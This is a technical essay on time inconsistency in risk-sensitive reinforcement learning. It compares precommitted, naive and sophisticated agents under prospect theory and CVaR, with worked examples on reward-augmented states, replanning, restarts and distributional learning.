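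## What does adding the reward so far to the agent's state settle, and what does it leave open?

A policy can carry out the best initial plan only if its inputs distinguish situations where the plan requires different actions. Designers therefore often add the total reward so far to the agent's state, which gives a reward-augmented state. Some researchers call this total the "stock" and the technique "stock augmentation".

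Adding the reward so far to the agent's state lets a policy express the best initial plan for CPT returns, provided that the agent also knows the time and may randomise. Once the agent weights probabilities, however, the addition is generally not enough to make a later re-evaluation agree with that plan.

### Expressing the best initial plan

Past rewards can matter even without probability weighting. Suppose half of an agent's episodes begin with a loss of 100 and the other half with a reward of 0. Either way, the agent then reaches the same state, where it can accept or decline an even bet of 100. The reference point is a return of 0, and the value function has Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters.

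| Reward so far | Value of declining | Value of accepting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −129.5 | −119.1 | accept |
| 0 | 0 | −36.0 | decline |

After a loss, the bet offers a chance to get back to 0, and a second loss of 100 hurts less than the first, so the best plan is to accept after a loss and decline otherwise. A policy based only on the state has to make the same choice in every episode. Always declining is worth −64.7 on average and always accepting −77.6, so the better choice is to decline, even when the agent is 100 down. If more than about 78% of the bets followed a loss, always accepting would be better.

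Under expected utility, a few value functions make the reward so far irrelevant to the choice of action. With an exponential function such as 1 − e^(−x/2), past rewards multiply everything that depends on the future by the same positive factor, so they don't change the ranking of the actions. Lepel and Barakat prove in their Proposition 2 that probability weighting can make past rewards matter even with such a function. In their example, the first step pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing. The weighting curve is again the one that rises very steeply up to a probability of 0.1.

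The best policy that depends only on the state and the time gambles 40% of the time, for a CPT value of about 0.616. A policy that also depends on the first reward can gamble 40% of the time after a 1 and never after a 0, for a value of about 0.625. Both policies reach the top return of 3 in 10% of episodes, which is where the steep part of the curve ends. But the first policy also gambles after a 0, which cannot lead to a return of 3 and leaves the agent with nothing in another 10% of episodes.

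Proposition 3 shows that a policy that depends only on the state, time and reward so far can match the CPT value of any policy that uses the full history. At each combination of state, time and reward so far, the new policy chooses each action as often as the original policy does there, averaged over all the histories that lead to that combination. If the two policies have the same probability of reaching each combination at one step, they also do at the next step, and so on until the end. The reward so far is then the return, so both policies have the same return distribution and the same CPT value. The proposition assumes that the state and action determine the reward, but a designer can convert random rewards into random transitions by adding intermediate states.

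The new policy may have to randomise where the old one's choice depended on the history. If the old policy accepted a bet after one history and declined it after another with the same reward so far, the new policy accepts it with some probability in both cases. In Barberis's casino, a gambler who may randomise therefore needs to know only the number of bets so far and the current winnings, not the order of the wins and losses.

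Most of Lepel and Barakat's networks took only the current state as input, which they judged sufficient for decent performance in simple simulations. In a small test, they compared such a policy with one that also saw the reward so far. The first step pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, after which the agent chooses between a sure 1, an even chance of 3 or nothing, and a sure 0. Over 20 training runs, the policy that saw the reward so far did better when the value function was neither linear nor exponential, but had no advantage when it was exponential. Expected utility theory predicts this pattern, but Proposition 2 shows that once probability weighting is added, an exponential value function does not guarantee that the agent can ignore the reward so far.

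### Agreement when only the value function is curved

In the betting example, including the loss in the state also keeps the agent to its initial plan, which is to accept the bet after a loss. When it reaches that point and scores its whole-episode return again, accepting scores −119.1 and declining scores −129.5, so it still accepts. If it forgot the loss and scored only future rewards, accepting would score −36.0 and declining would score 0, so it would decline. An agent that moved its reference point to its current wealth would make the same comparison and also decline. The match between the plan and the later choice therefore depends on a fixed reference point as well as on including the reward so far.

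When agents maximize any expected utility of the return, adding the reward so far to the state makes the precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents act alike, except perhaps where two actions tie. The score at the start is the average of the scores at later combinations of state, time and reward so far, weighted by their true probabilities, so improving the plan at any one of them improves the average. Bellman's principle therefore holds on the augmented state.

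In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) show that an ordinary reinforcement learner can maximise the mean value of the return once its state includes the reward so far. At each step, the designer replaces the original reward with the change in value, v(new sum) − v(old sum). Over an episode, these new rewards add up to the value of the return. In the betting example, the first loss gives the agent a reward of −129.5. Winning the bet then gives +129.5 and losing it gives −108.8, so accepting has a mean reward of about +10.3. A learner that sees the sum and maximises its mean reward will accept. They also prove that no such step-by-step rewards exist for a score that isn't an expected utility, which excludes CPT with probability weighting.

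In their framework the sum can start at a number other than zero, so one trained agent can pursue different targets. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and is penalized by the distance between its final sum and zero. If its sum starts at −3, it should collect three apples and stop, and if it starts at −2, it should stop after two. They trained a single network this way to reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong.

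### Why the agreement fails under probability weighting

Ávila Pires and colleagues also ask which scores an algorithm can optimise by working backwards on the augmented state. For every state and sum, their algorithm keeps the whole distribution of returns instead of a single number. It chooses the action whose distribution scores highest, then moves back one step. For episodes of finite length without discounting, they find that a single condition is both necessary and sufficient for this to work. They call it indifference to mixtures. Let K be the score, and let η and η′ be two ways of assigning a distribution of returns to each state s and sum c. The condition is:

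if K(η(s, c)) ≥ K(η′(s, c)) for every s and c, then K(η(S, C)) ≥ K(η′(S, C)) when chance selects the state S and the sum C.

The condition requires that if one plan is at least as good as another in every situation that could arise, it is also at least as good before the agent knows which situation will arise. Every expected utility meets this condition, because the score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts. A few other scores also meet it, such as one that is 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. They prove that for any score that violates the condition, there is an environment in which an agent can know the optimal return distributions, choose the action that looks best in each state, and still do worse than the optimum.

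CPT violates it in the two-decision example from the first section. The table compares the two plans that involve entering at A:

| Situation | Take the 3000 at B | Gamble at B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches B (probability 0.25) | 1147.8 | 898.1 |
| The episode ends with nothing (probability 0.75) | 0 | 0 |
| Seen from A, before chance decides | 333.7 | 385.5 |

Taking the 3000 is better at B and makes no difference if the agent never reaches B, yet it is worse when judged from A. Adding a 75% chance of nothing to both options reverses their order. The reward so far is 0 in all three rows, so adding it to the state gives the agent no new information.

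A policy can still express the precommitted plan, since the plan only has to specify an action for B. But an agent that applies CPT again at B will take the 3000 whether or not it sees the reward so far. The backward algorithm with a CPT score selects the 3000 at B and then the sure 800 at A, as the sophisticated agent does.

### What else the agent would have to remember

The agent at B has no information about the risk it ran of not getting there. If it remembers that it had only a 0.25 chance of reaching B, it can weight the 3000 by w⁺(0.25) and the gamble by w⁺(0.25 × 0.8). The values are then 333.7 and 385.5, as they were at A, and the agent keeps to its plan. This follows Machina's view that risks already borne should still count.

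The probability of reaching B is sufficient here only because the other branch pays nothing. Suppose it pays 3500 instead. From A, planning to take the 3000 at B is now worth about 1243, and planning to gamble there is worth about 1085. Taking the 3000 is now the better plan, although the state, the sum, the odds of reaching B and the options there have not changed. A lost gamble, which previously only added to the many episodes that ended with nothing, would now be the only way to end with nothing. Gambling would reduce the chance of getting at least 3000 from 1 to 0.95, and the weight of that chance from 1 to 0.79.

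In general, the agent has to remember how returns are distributed in the branches it did not enter. If those branches contain decisions, the distribution depends on what the agent would have done there, so its memory has to include part of the plan. It is then simpler to store the whole plan and follow it.

Alternatively, the agent could store the local utility function φ of the best plan. If it uses φ together with the state, time and sum, it has no reason to depart from that plan. But someone has to find the best plan before computing φ. Also, where the best plan randomises, as it does at A, both actions have the same value under φ, so an agent that relied on φ alone would have no reason to keep to the right probabilities.

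### Conditional value-at-risk and the threshold method

For some scores that distort probabilities, such as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the agent needs to carry only one number from the start of the episode. CVaR at level τ is the mean return over the worst fraction τ of episodes. Lepel and Barakat list it as a special case of CPT. It corresponds to a linear value function with a weighting curve that ignores the best outcomes.

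CVaR is time-inconsistent too. Ávila Pires and colleagues show with a numerical example that it violates the independence axiom, and their numbers can be turned into a decision problem. Half of all episodes end at once with a return of 2. In the other half, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and an even chance of 2 or −1. With τ = 0.5, CVaR is the average return over the worst half of episodes. If the agent plans to take the 0, that average is 0. If it plans to gamble, it gets −1 in a quarter of all episodes and 2 in the rest, so the average is 0.5 and gambling is the better plan. But if the agent computes CVaR afresh when the choice arrives, the sure option is worth 0 and the gamble −1, so it takes the sure option.

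Bäuerle and Ott introduced a solution in 2011 that uses another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR_τ(R) = max over b of ( b − E[max(b − R, 0)] / τ )

For a fixed threshold b, the best policy has the smallest expected shortfall of the return R below b. Finding it is an expected-utility problem, so the state, the time and the reward so far are enough to solve it. The designer solves it for many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest value. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that searching a fine enough grid of thresholds comes as close to the best CVaR as the designer wants.

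In the example, the best threshold is 2. Taking the 0 leaves the agent 2 short, while gambling leaves it 3 short half the time, or 1.5 on average. An agent that keeps the threshold of 2 from the start of the episode therefore gambles, as it planned to. If it looked for the best threshold again when making the choice, it would take the 0.

Up to a constant, −max(b − R, 0)/τ is the local utility function of CVaR at the best plan, and the designer can find it by searching over the single number b. A similar search cannot work for CPT, at least in this form, even over a larger family of utility functions. It would require each plan's score to equal the highest of its expected utilities under the functions in the family. With such a score, a random mixture of two plans cannot beat the better one. The utility function that gives the mixture its highest expected utility gives it an average of the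 two plans' expected utilities, and neither of those can exceed that plan's own score. Under CPT, a mixture can beat both plans, as the best randomised plan at A does.

### Carrying a risk level instead

The threshold method has a practical drawback: the algorithm has to find good actions for every value the sum of rewards can take, and that range can be very wide. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed that a CVaR agent should instead keep track of its current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. Many later methods built on this idea, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the approach can give the wrong answer.

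The idea starts from a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy. Let p_s be the probability that the next state is s. Then

CVaR_α(R) = min over ζ of Σ_s ζ_s × CVaR_{α ζ_s / p_s}(R | s)

The weights ζ_s are non-negative, add up to 1, and cannot exceed p_s/α. If bad returns are concentrated in one of the next states, the minimum gives that state a larger weight. A larger share of that state's returns then belongs to the worst fraction overall, so the risk level rises when the agent reaches that state. To find a good policy, Chow and colleagues moved the choice of action inside the minimum, so the algorithm picks the best action separately for each state and risk level.

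Hau and colleagues give an example in which this step fails. An episode begins in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The risk level is 0.5, so CVaR is the average return over the worst half of episodes. If the agent takes the sure 0, that average is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, which average −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the risk-level method gives 4.

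The error arises because the calculation allows a different action in state 1 for each choice of the weights ζ. The sure 0 does worst when all the weight is on state 1, but the risk level there is then 1, so the algorithm can switch to the gamble, which has a mean of 40. The gamble does worst when state 1 has a weight of 0.4, and the algorithm can then switch to the sure 0. With this switching, the lowest value is 4. The weights are only a device for calculating CVaR. A real agent takes one action in state 1, so it cannot combine the advantages of both.

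A finer grid of risk levels does not fix this. Hau and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the problem because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. Their result doesn't affect methods that track the accumulated reward. They also show that a risk-level method is correct for value-at-risk, a quantile of the return distribution. This is because the value-at-risk formula has a maximum over the weights where the CVaR formula has a minimum, and swapping two maxima doesn't change the result.

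Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, looked for the cause of the failure. They found that the value computed for a policy that acts on the risk level can be higher than the policy's true CVaR, but never lower. They also built an environment where no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, whichever algorithm produces it. They recommend training separate policies for the risk levels of interest.

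None of these proofs is about CPT in general, but they are a reason for caution. A designer might have a CPT agent carry an updated weighting curve from step to step, much as the agent at B could use w⁺(0.25p) in place of w⁺(p). Such a rule may evaluate a fixed policy correctly but still select the wrong one, so it needs a separate proof that it finds the optimal policy.

### When knowing the time is enough

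Time inconsistency that comes from discounting is easier to repair. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at step t has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, moving a reward from step 0 to step 1 halves its weight, while moving it from step 9 to step 10 reduces its weight by only an eleventh. An agent that restarts the clock at every step halves the weight of a reward whenever it is delayed from the current step to the next, so the agent abandons plans to wait for later rewards. An agent that knows the time can keep using the weights from step 0. Unlike the memory that CPT would require, the time doesn't depend on the agent's policy or on the branches it didn't enter.

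In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) built agents of this kind, with policies that depend on the time, the state and a discounted version of the sum. They call the policies time-consistent, but derive them by assuming that the agent commits to its objective at step 0, so "precommitted" would also be accurate. Their framework covers CVaR and several other risk measures, and the designer chooses the starting sum in much the same way as the threshold. Their proof that the policies are optimal assumes indifference to mixtures, so it does not extend to CPT with probability weighting.

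They tested a version of the method on 50 Atari games against an earlier method that used the same hyperbolic discounting but restarted its objective at every step. They trained each agent for 40 million frames, with three runs per game. The agents that kept the initial objective did better in 39 of the 50 games. The mean improvement was 39.89% and the median 18.14%, so a minority of games with large gains probably accounts for much of the mean.

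Moghimi and colleagues also gave the time to an agent that kept restarting its objective, and their own method still did considerably better. This suggests that the improvement came from keeping the initial objective, and that knowing the time was not enough by itself. The experiment did not use probability weighting, and knowing the time would not help with the reversal at B, where the agent already knows it is at the second step.

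## When does replanning or further learning make the agent abandon its first plan?

Replanning during an episode, or training further after the agent has learned a good policy, does not by itself turn a precommitted agent into a naive one. The agent has no reason to abandon its plan, however often it replans or learns, as long as the planner or training update still computes the CPT value from the start of the original episode. The best plan can change if the value is computed from the current state instead.

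### Replanning during an episode

The standard form of replanning in engineering is receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a controller that estimates the current state, plans a fixed number of steps ahead from that state, applies only the first action, then takes new measurements and repeats. Frequent replanning lets the controller correct for disturbances and for errors in its model.

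Suppose such a planner maximises the CPT value from the current state and always plans to the end of the episode. In the two-decision example, it enters at A planning to gamble, but if it reaches B, it solves the problem again and takes the 3000. This is the naive agent as Hu and Zhou define it. In *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, Wei and Yong (2025) treat the planning time as a fixed parameter in a precommitted control and as a variable that tracks the current time in a naive one.

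A planner can also replan at B without moving the start of the objective:

| What the planner maximises at B | Take the 3000 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPT value computed from B | 1147.8 | 898.1 | 3000 |
| CPT value computed from A | 333.7 | 385.5 | gamble |
| Average of the local utility function φ, fixed at A | 725 | 747 | gamble |

All three planners use the same model and replan at the same moment, but only the one that computes CPT from B abandons the plan. The planner that computes CPT from A has to keep track of the 75% of episodes that end with nothing, and the one that uses φ works only if the plan has already been found.

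A planner that keeps its original objective can still change its plan when it learns new odds. Suppose it learns at B that the gamble wins only half the time. Computed from A, gambling is now worth 307.1, which is less than 333.7, so it takes the 3000. It changed its plan because the odds are different, so this is not time inconsistency. (A planner that uses φ would have to recompute it for the new odds.) Lesmana and Pun argue in favour of sophisticated policies that an online agent acting for a human should keep its plan open to re-evaluation so that it can respond to changes in the environment. But an agent can update its odds and still score its plans from the original start.

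CVaR produces the same split between planners. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), an agent gets 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a second state. There it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At a risk level of 0.1, CVaR averages the worst tenth of episodes, which from the start are those that reach the second state. The gamble's mean is 0.7, so the agent plans to gamble. If it applies the same risk level again on arrival, the worst tenth of outcomes is the −2 alone, so it takes the 0. Gagne and Dayan preserve the plan by raising the level from 0.1 to 1 at the second state, so that the agent maximises the mean there. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) uses the same numbers, written as costs, and notes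 that optimising a risk measure of the whole episode gives a precommitment strategy.

The reversal can also happen in every episode. In *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) describe a process that moves up or down twice and costs 100 if the two moves differ. The planner doesn't know whether the chance of moving up is 0.4 or 0.6, so it judges each option by the higher of the two expected costs. At the start that cost is 48, so the planner intends to turn down a chance to swap the remaining risk for a sure cost of 50 after the first move. After the first move the expected cost is 60, whichever way the process went, so the planner always makes the swap.

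Like the threshold method, some recent CVaR algorithms avoid this by fixing a parameter before the episode begins. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), the agent searches for the best starting budget only in the initial state, and afterwards only updates it with each reward. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) treats a wider class of risk measures similarly, with one parameter chosen at the start and ordinary dynamic programming on the state and accumulated cost.

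### Search on top of a trained policy

Some systems combine a trained policy with a search at run time. In Monte Carlo tree search, the agent simulates many continuations from the current state and builds a tree of the most promising ones. It takes the action that scores best, then searches again from the next state. The trained policy can choose the actions once a simulation goes beyond the tree.

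Suppose the trained policy enters at A and gambles at B, and the search scores actions by their CPT value from the current state. The simulations at A use the trained policy at B, so entering scores 385.5 and the agent enters. At B, the agent searches again and takes the 3000 instead of gambling. The simulations at A were wrong about B because they used the trained policy there instead of another search. The combined system is therefore naive, although the trained policy inside it is still precommitted. If the simulations also ran the search at B, they would show the agent taking the 3000, and the agent would take the 800 at A.

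A search can instead keep the objective of the whole episode. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that add the rewards already received to the simulated future rewards and apply the utility function to the total. The agent replans after every action, but because the algorithms maximise an expected utility of the whole return, the plan stays the same, apart from ties and sampling error. With φ as the utility function, this kind of search should also be compatible with a policy trained on CPT returns. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) does something comparable for a limit on the CVaR of costs, starting the search with a cost budget for the episode and carrying the remainder into later states.

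Other searches are consistent over time but pursue a different objective. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR at every node of the tree to values that already include the CVaR of the nodes below. The paper notes that this nested CVaR is not the CVaR of the total return. The algorithms' error relative to the nested value shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations, so more simulations bring the agent closer to the nested objective and not to the plan of a policy trained on whole episodes.

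The two objectives can differ greatly. Gagne and Dayan built a problem in which an agent with nested CVaR accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5. Nesting CPT has a similar effect in the two-decision example. If the gamble were the only option at B, a nested calculation would value it at 898.1 at B, then multiply that value by w⁺(0.25) to get 261. Evaluated over the whole episode, the same plan has a CPT value of 385.5. The nested agent would take the 800, and the whole-episode agent would usually enter.

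### How often the agent has to replan

In the two-decision example, replanning once at B is enough to change the outcome. In longer episodes, the timing of replanning affects which plan the agent abandons and when. For example, suppose an agent with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters has won the first two bets in Barberis's five-bet casino and is $20 ahead. Stopping is worth 13.96 and betting until the first loss is worth 14.36, so the agent continues. If it wins again and replans at $30, stopping is worth 19.95 and the best plan for continuing is worth 19.77, so it stops. If it doesn't replan until $40, it stops there instead.

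| When the agent replans | What it does if it keeps winning | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| After the second bet only | places all five bets | $50 or $30 |
| After the second and fourth bets | stops after four | $40 |
| After every bet | stops after three | $30 |

An agent that follows each plan for several steps before replanning lies between the precommitted agent, which never replans, and the naive agent, which replans at every step.

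Replanning doesn't make the agent abandon its first plan if it doesn't weight probabilities, keeps its reference point fixed and includes the reward so far, because the plans it makes at different states then agree. Discounting at a constant rate doesn't make it abandon the plan either. Wei and Yong show that moving the start of the problem then multiplies the whole objective by a constant, so the rest of an optimal plan stays optimal.

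Even with probability weighting, the plan and the later choice often coincide. An agent at A plans to gamble at B if the chance of winning 4000 there is above about 59%, but an agent at B gambles only if it is above about 94%. Between these values, replanning reverses the plan. At 95%, the agent gambles whether or not it replans. The reversal also affects behavior only if the agent reaches B. With the original odds, three out of four episodes in which the agent enters never reach B, and the naive and precommitted agents behave identically in those episodes.

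A replanning agent can also drop its plans for reasons unrelated to CPT. Many controllers look a fixed number of steps ahead, so each new plan covers some time that the last one ignored. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) shows for a simple investment problem that decisions made with a moving horizon are generally not time-consistent. *LePlanner* (2026), a controller that plans with a learned model of its environment, at first scored a plan only by the predicted distance to the goal at the end of a five-block horizon. For a goal one block away, a plan that arrived at once and a plan that put off arrival until the end both scored 0.0140. Each replan started a new horizon, so the controller could keep postponing its arrival. It settled just outside the range that counted as success, and four times as many steps made no difference. Scoring early arrival as well reduced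 the problem. An agent that always plans to the fixed end of the episode doesn't have this problem.

### Further training

A precommitted learner stays precommitted if it trains further on full episodes from the original start, because the objective is the same. Its policy may still change, either because it has not yet reached a maximum or because the environment has changed, but any change is toward the plan that is best when evaluated from that start.

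The result changes if the updates at B use only the returns of episodes that reached B, as though B were a new start. Training then raises the CPT value computed from B, where the 3000 is better. If the policy at A doesn't change straight away, the agent enters and takes the 3000, as a naive agent would. Further updates at A would then use returns from episodes in which the agent took the 3000, and on those returns entering is worth 333.7, while the sure 800 is worth 358.7. Continued learning can therefore make the agent sophisticated, because it learns at A from what it later does at B.

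A designer may also cut long episodes into segments and treat each one as an episode. If the cut falls between A and B, the segment ends before any reward from B arrives, so entering earns nothing and the agent takes the 800 without making any prediction about B. In the casino, a cut after every bet would make a loss-averse agent refuse to play at all, because it would judge each bet separately and turn it down. Unless the designer carries over the reward so far, cutting also resets it, so the agent in the earlier betting example would ignore its loss and decline the bet.

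When designers cut episodes into segments for training on mean returns, they often add an estimate of the average reward still to come. A single number cannot replace the missing rewards for CPT, because the weight of a late outcome depends on the return distribution over all episodes. Replacing the rest of the episode with its CPT value leads to the nested objective and the same error as above, a value of 261 for a plan worth 385.5. Cutting the data for convenience does no harm if the designer rejoins the segments before sorting the returns.

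Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that a risk measure of the whole return doesn't suit an agent that learns from an endless stream of experience. If the return covers the whole stream, computing its risk takes unlimited memory, and if the return stops at some step, later events can't affect it. They suggest testing for time consistency by asking whether new information can change how risky the agent considers one thing relative to another. This test is too broad to identify a naive agent, since an agent that has learned better odds would also fail it. But their argument does show that someone has to decide where a continuing agent's return begins, and for a CPT agent that decision also determines the best plan.

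### Training from several start states

Designers often start training episodes partway through a task. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) proposes restarting from states the agent has already visited. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses a theoretical result suggesting that learning is more efficient if episodes begin in the kinds of states the optimal policy visits. Both papers are about mean returns, for which the start states affect how quickly an agent learns but not which action is best in a given state, as long as the policy can choose its action in each state freely.

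With CPT, the possible start states can change which action is best. Lepel and Barakat's algorithm sorts the returns of all episodes together, wherever they began, and computes one CPT value from them. This treats the random start state as part of the gamble, so the learner is precommitted to the plan that is best when judged before it knows where it will start.

To see the effect, remove the 800 option from the example, so that an agent at A always enters. Let a share s of the training episodes start at B and the rest at A. The chance of reaching B is 0.25 + 0.75s, and the two deterministic policies have these values:

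always take the 3000: w⁺(0.25 + 0.75s) × 1147.8

always gamble: w⁺(0.20 + 0.60s) × 1478.5

| Share of episodes that start at B | Take the 3000 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 333.7 | 385.5 |
| 50% | 560.1 | 621.9 |
| 85% | 798.5 | 799.0 |
| 90% | 858.7 | 829.5 |
| 100% | 1147.8 | 898.1 |

The better deterministic policy switches from the gamble to the 3000 when about 85% of episodes start at B. Episodes that start at B can't end with nothing before reaching it, so the sorted list of returns has fewer zeros. When few zeros are left, a lost gamble at B matters much more.

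If the policy can randomise, the change begins earlier. Always gambling is best until about 68% of episodes start at B. At that point the best gambling frequency drops abruptly from 100% to roughly 40% of visits, then falls towards zero as the share of episodes starting at B approaches 100%. When that share is 85%, gambling in about 13% of visits is worth 827, more than either deterministic policy.

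A designer could instead compute a separate CPT value for each start state and train the policy on their average, weighted by how often episodes start there. Gambling at B raises the value from A by 51.8 and lowers the value from B by 249.7. The average is therefore higher for taking the 3000 when more than about 17% of episodes start at B, whereas the threshold for the pooled value is 85%. The two training procedures can teach opposite actions even with the same environment, CPT parameters and start states.

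The separate values conflict because the policy has to choose one action at B for both kinds of episode. Lesmana and Pun describe time inconsistency in general as a conflict between the local problems that begin at different times and states. The difficulty also arises outside CPT, in robust decision processes, where the agent prepares for the least favourable transition probabilities. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example with two start states in which no policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from both.

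If the agent can tell how the episode began, for instance from a step counter, the separate values no longer conflict. The agent can follow the best plan for each start by gambling at B after starting at A and taking the 3000 after starting at B. Under the pooled value, this information doesn't help, because the score depends only on how often each return occurs overall.

A trained policy may not change when the best policy does. Always gambling at B is a local maximum of the pooled value for every mix of start states. Under that policy, every return is 0 or 4000, so φ favours the gamble for the same reason as in the original example. Even if all episodes start at B, exact gradient updates move the policy towards the 3000 only if it gambles in fewer than about 95% of its visits. A policy that has already learned from A to gamble almost every time could therefore continue to gamble, although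 the 3000 now has the higher value. Sampling noise or forced exploration might push its gambling rate below that threshold, so its behaviour can depend on the order of the training stages and how much it explores.

A designer can use restarts without changing the objective by estimating φ from full episodes that start at A and scoring the restarted episodes with the same φ. At B, the gamble then scores 747 against 725, whatever share of the episodes starts there. The designer must re-estimate φ from new full episodes whenever the policy changes, so restarted episodes can supplement those from A but not replace them.

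## Which learning methods produce an agent that anticipates its own later choices?

Naive and sophisticated agents both reapply CPT in every state they reach, and both would take the 3000 at B, but only the sophisticated agent expects this at A. Re-evaluating risk at every state therefore doesn't by itself make a learner naive. A learner anticipates its choice at B if its estimate for entering reflects the action it actually takes there, even if nobody programmed it to reason about its future selves.

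### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Many reinforcement learners store an estimate of the mean future return for each state and action. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued for learning the full distribution of that return instead. This approach, distributional reinforcement learning, relies on an equation that links each state to the next:

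Z(s, a) = R + Z(s′, a′)

Z(s, a) is the random return that follows action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. The equals sign means both sides have the same distribution. In practice, designers often discount later rewards. After each step, the learner moves its estimate of the left side towards the right side. In the original version, a′ is the action with the highest mean return.

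In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues instead let the agent choose actions by a distorted score. Their network takes a fraction such as 0.1 and outputs the return that the agent will fall below 10% of the time. The agent scores each action by averaging these outputs over unevenly spread fractions and takes the one with the highest score. It uses the same rule to pick a′ during learning. The distortion affects only the choice of action, so the distribution that the learner passes back from s′ to s keeps its true probabilities. Gagne and Dayan's agent with a fixed risk level also follows this rule.

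Dabney and colleagues tried Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve, with a γ of 0.71, as one of their distortions. They used only this part of CPT, without a reference point or value function, and the way they applied the curve reversed its usual effect. Their agent draws fractions evenly between 0 and 1, converts each with the curve, and averages the returns at the converted fractions. Because the curve is steep near 0 and 1, few converted fractions land there. Only about 3% of the draws come from the best tenth of returns, whereas CPT with the same curve would give the best tenth of a set of gains a weight of about 17%. Dabney and colleagues note that this distortion reduces the impact of the tails. To reproduce CPT's overweighting, a designer would need the inverse of the curve, counting down from the best gain.

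On six Atari games, the agent with this weighting scored almost the same as one that maximised the mean. The scores were ordinary mean returns, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a CPT agent would behave. It also wasn't designed to distinguish precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents.

### Tracing the rule back from B

Suppose a distributional learner scores its options with the full CPT formula and the median parameters. In the two-decision example, its estimates settle as follows:

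| State | Action | Distribution the learner stores | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | take the 3000 | 3000 for certain | 1147.8 |
| B | gamble | 4000 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | 898.1 |
| A | enter | 3000 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 | 333.7 |
| A | take the 800 | 800 for certain | 358.7 |

The learner prefers the 3000 at B, so it passes that action's distribution back to A. The gamble made entering attractive to the precommitted agent, but it no longer contributes to the learner's estimate for entering. The learner therefore takes the 800, like the sophisticated agent. It learns this choice from experience, whereas the backward algorithm in the section on reward-augmented states computes it from known odds.

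This depends on using the same rule for learning and for acting. Suppose a designer trains the learner in the original way, with a′ as the action of highest mean, and adds the CPT score only after training. The gamble at B has a mean of 3200, so the learner passes the gamble's distribution back to A. Entering at A then appears to offer a 20% chance of 4000, which has a CPT score of 385.5, and the agent enters. At B it applies CPT and takes the 3000. This agent behaves like the naive one because its estimates describe the policy it followed during training, not the one it follows now.

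The score must also cover the return of the whole episode. A standard distributional learner scores only future rewards, like the agent in the earlier betting example that forgot its loss. It could still anticipate its own choices correctly, but those choices would reflect a different preference. A reward-augmented state that includes the time avoids this, provided the learner adds the reward so far to every possible future return before applying CPT.

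Finally, the estimates have to converge, which in episodes of finite length happens from the last decision backwards. The distributions at the last decision don't depend on any later choice, so with enough data they become accurate and the best action there stops changing. The distributions one step earlier can then converge too, and so on back to the start. This argument assumes exact estimates, no ties between actions, and enough exploration to keep visiting every state and action, since a learner that always takes the 800 gets no further data about B.

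### What later analyses found

Researchers analysing the rule have mostly treated its results as failures because they judged them against other objectives. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), Lim and Malik proved that for CVaR the rule in general finds neither the policy with the best CVaR of the whole return nor the one with the best nested CVaR. Their two main counterexamples are easy to follow with a risk level of 0.4.

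In the first, half of all episodes pay 1 and end. In the other half, the agent chooses between a sure 0.1 and an even chance of 1 or nothing. Evaluated from the start, a plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0.375, and a plan to take the sure 0.1 has a CVaR of 0.1. When the choice arrives, the preference reverses, as in the earlier CVaR examples, so the rule takes the sure 0.1 and misses the best plan.

In the second example, the agent chooses at the start between a sure 0.1 and a gamble that gives 1 unless two 50% chances in a row both fail. Nested CVaR first replaces the second chance with its score of 0, then scores the whole gamble at 0, so the agent takes the sure 0.1. The distributional rule keeps the true probabilities and scores the gamble at 0.375, so the agent takes the gamble.

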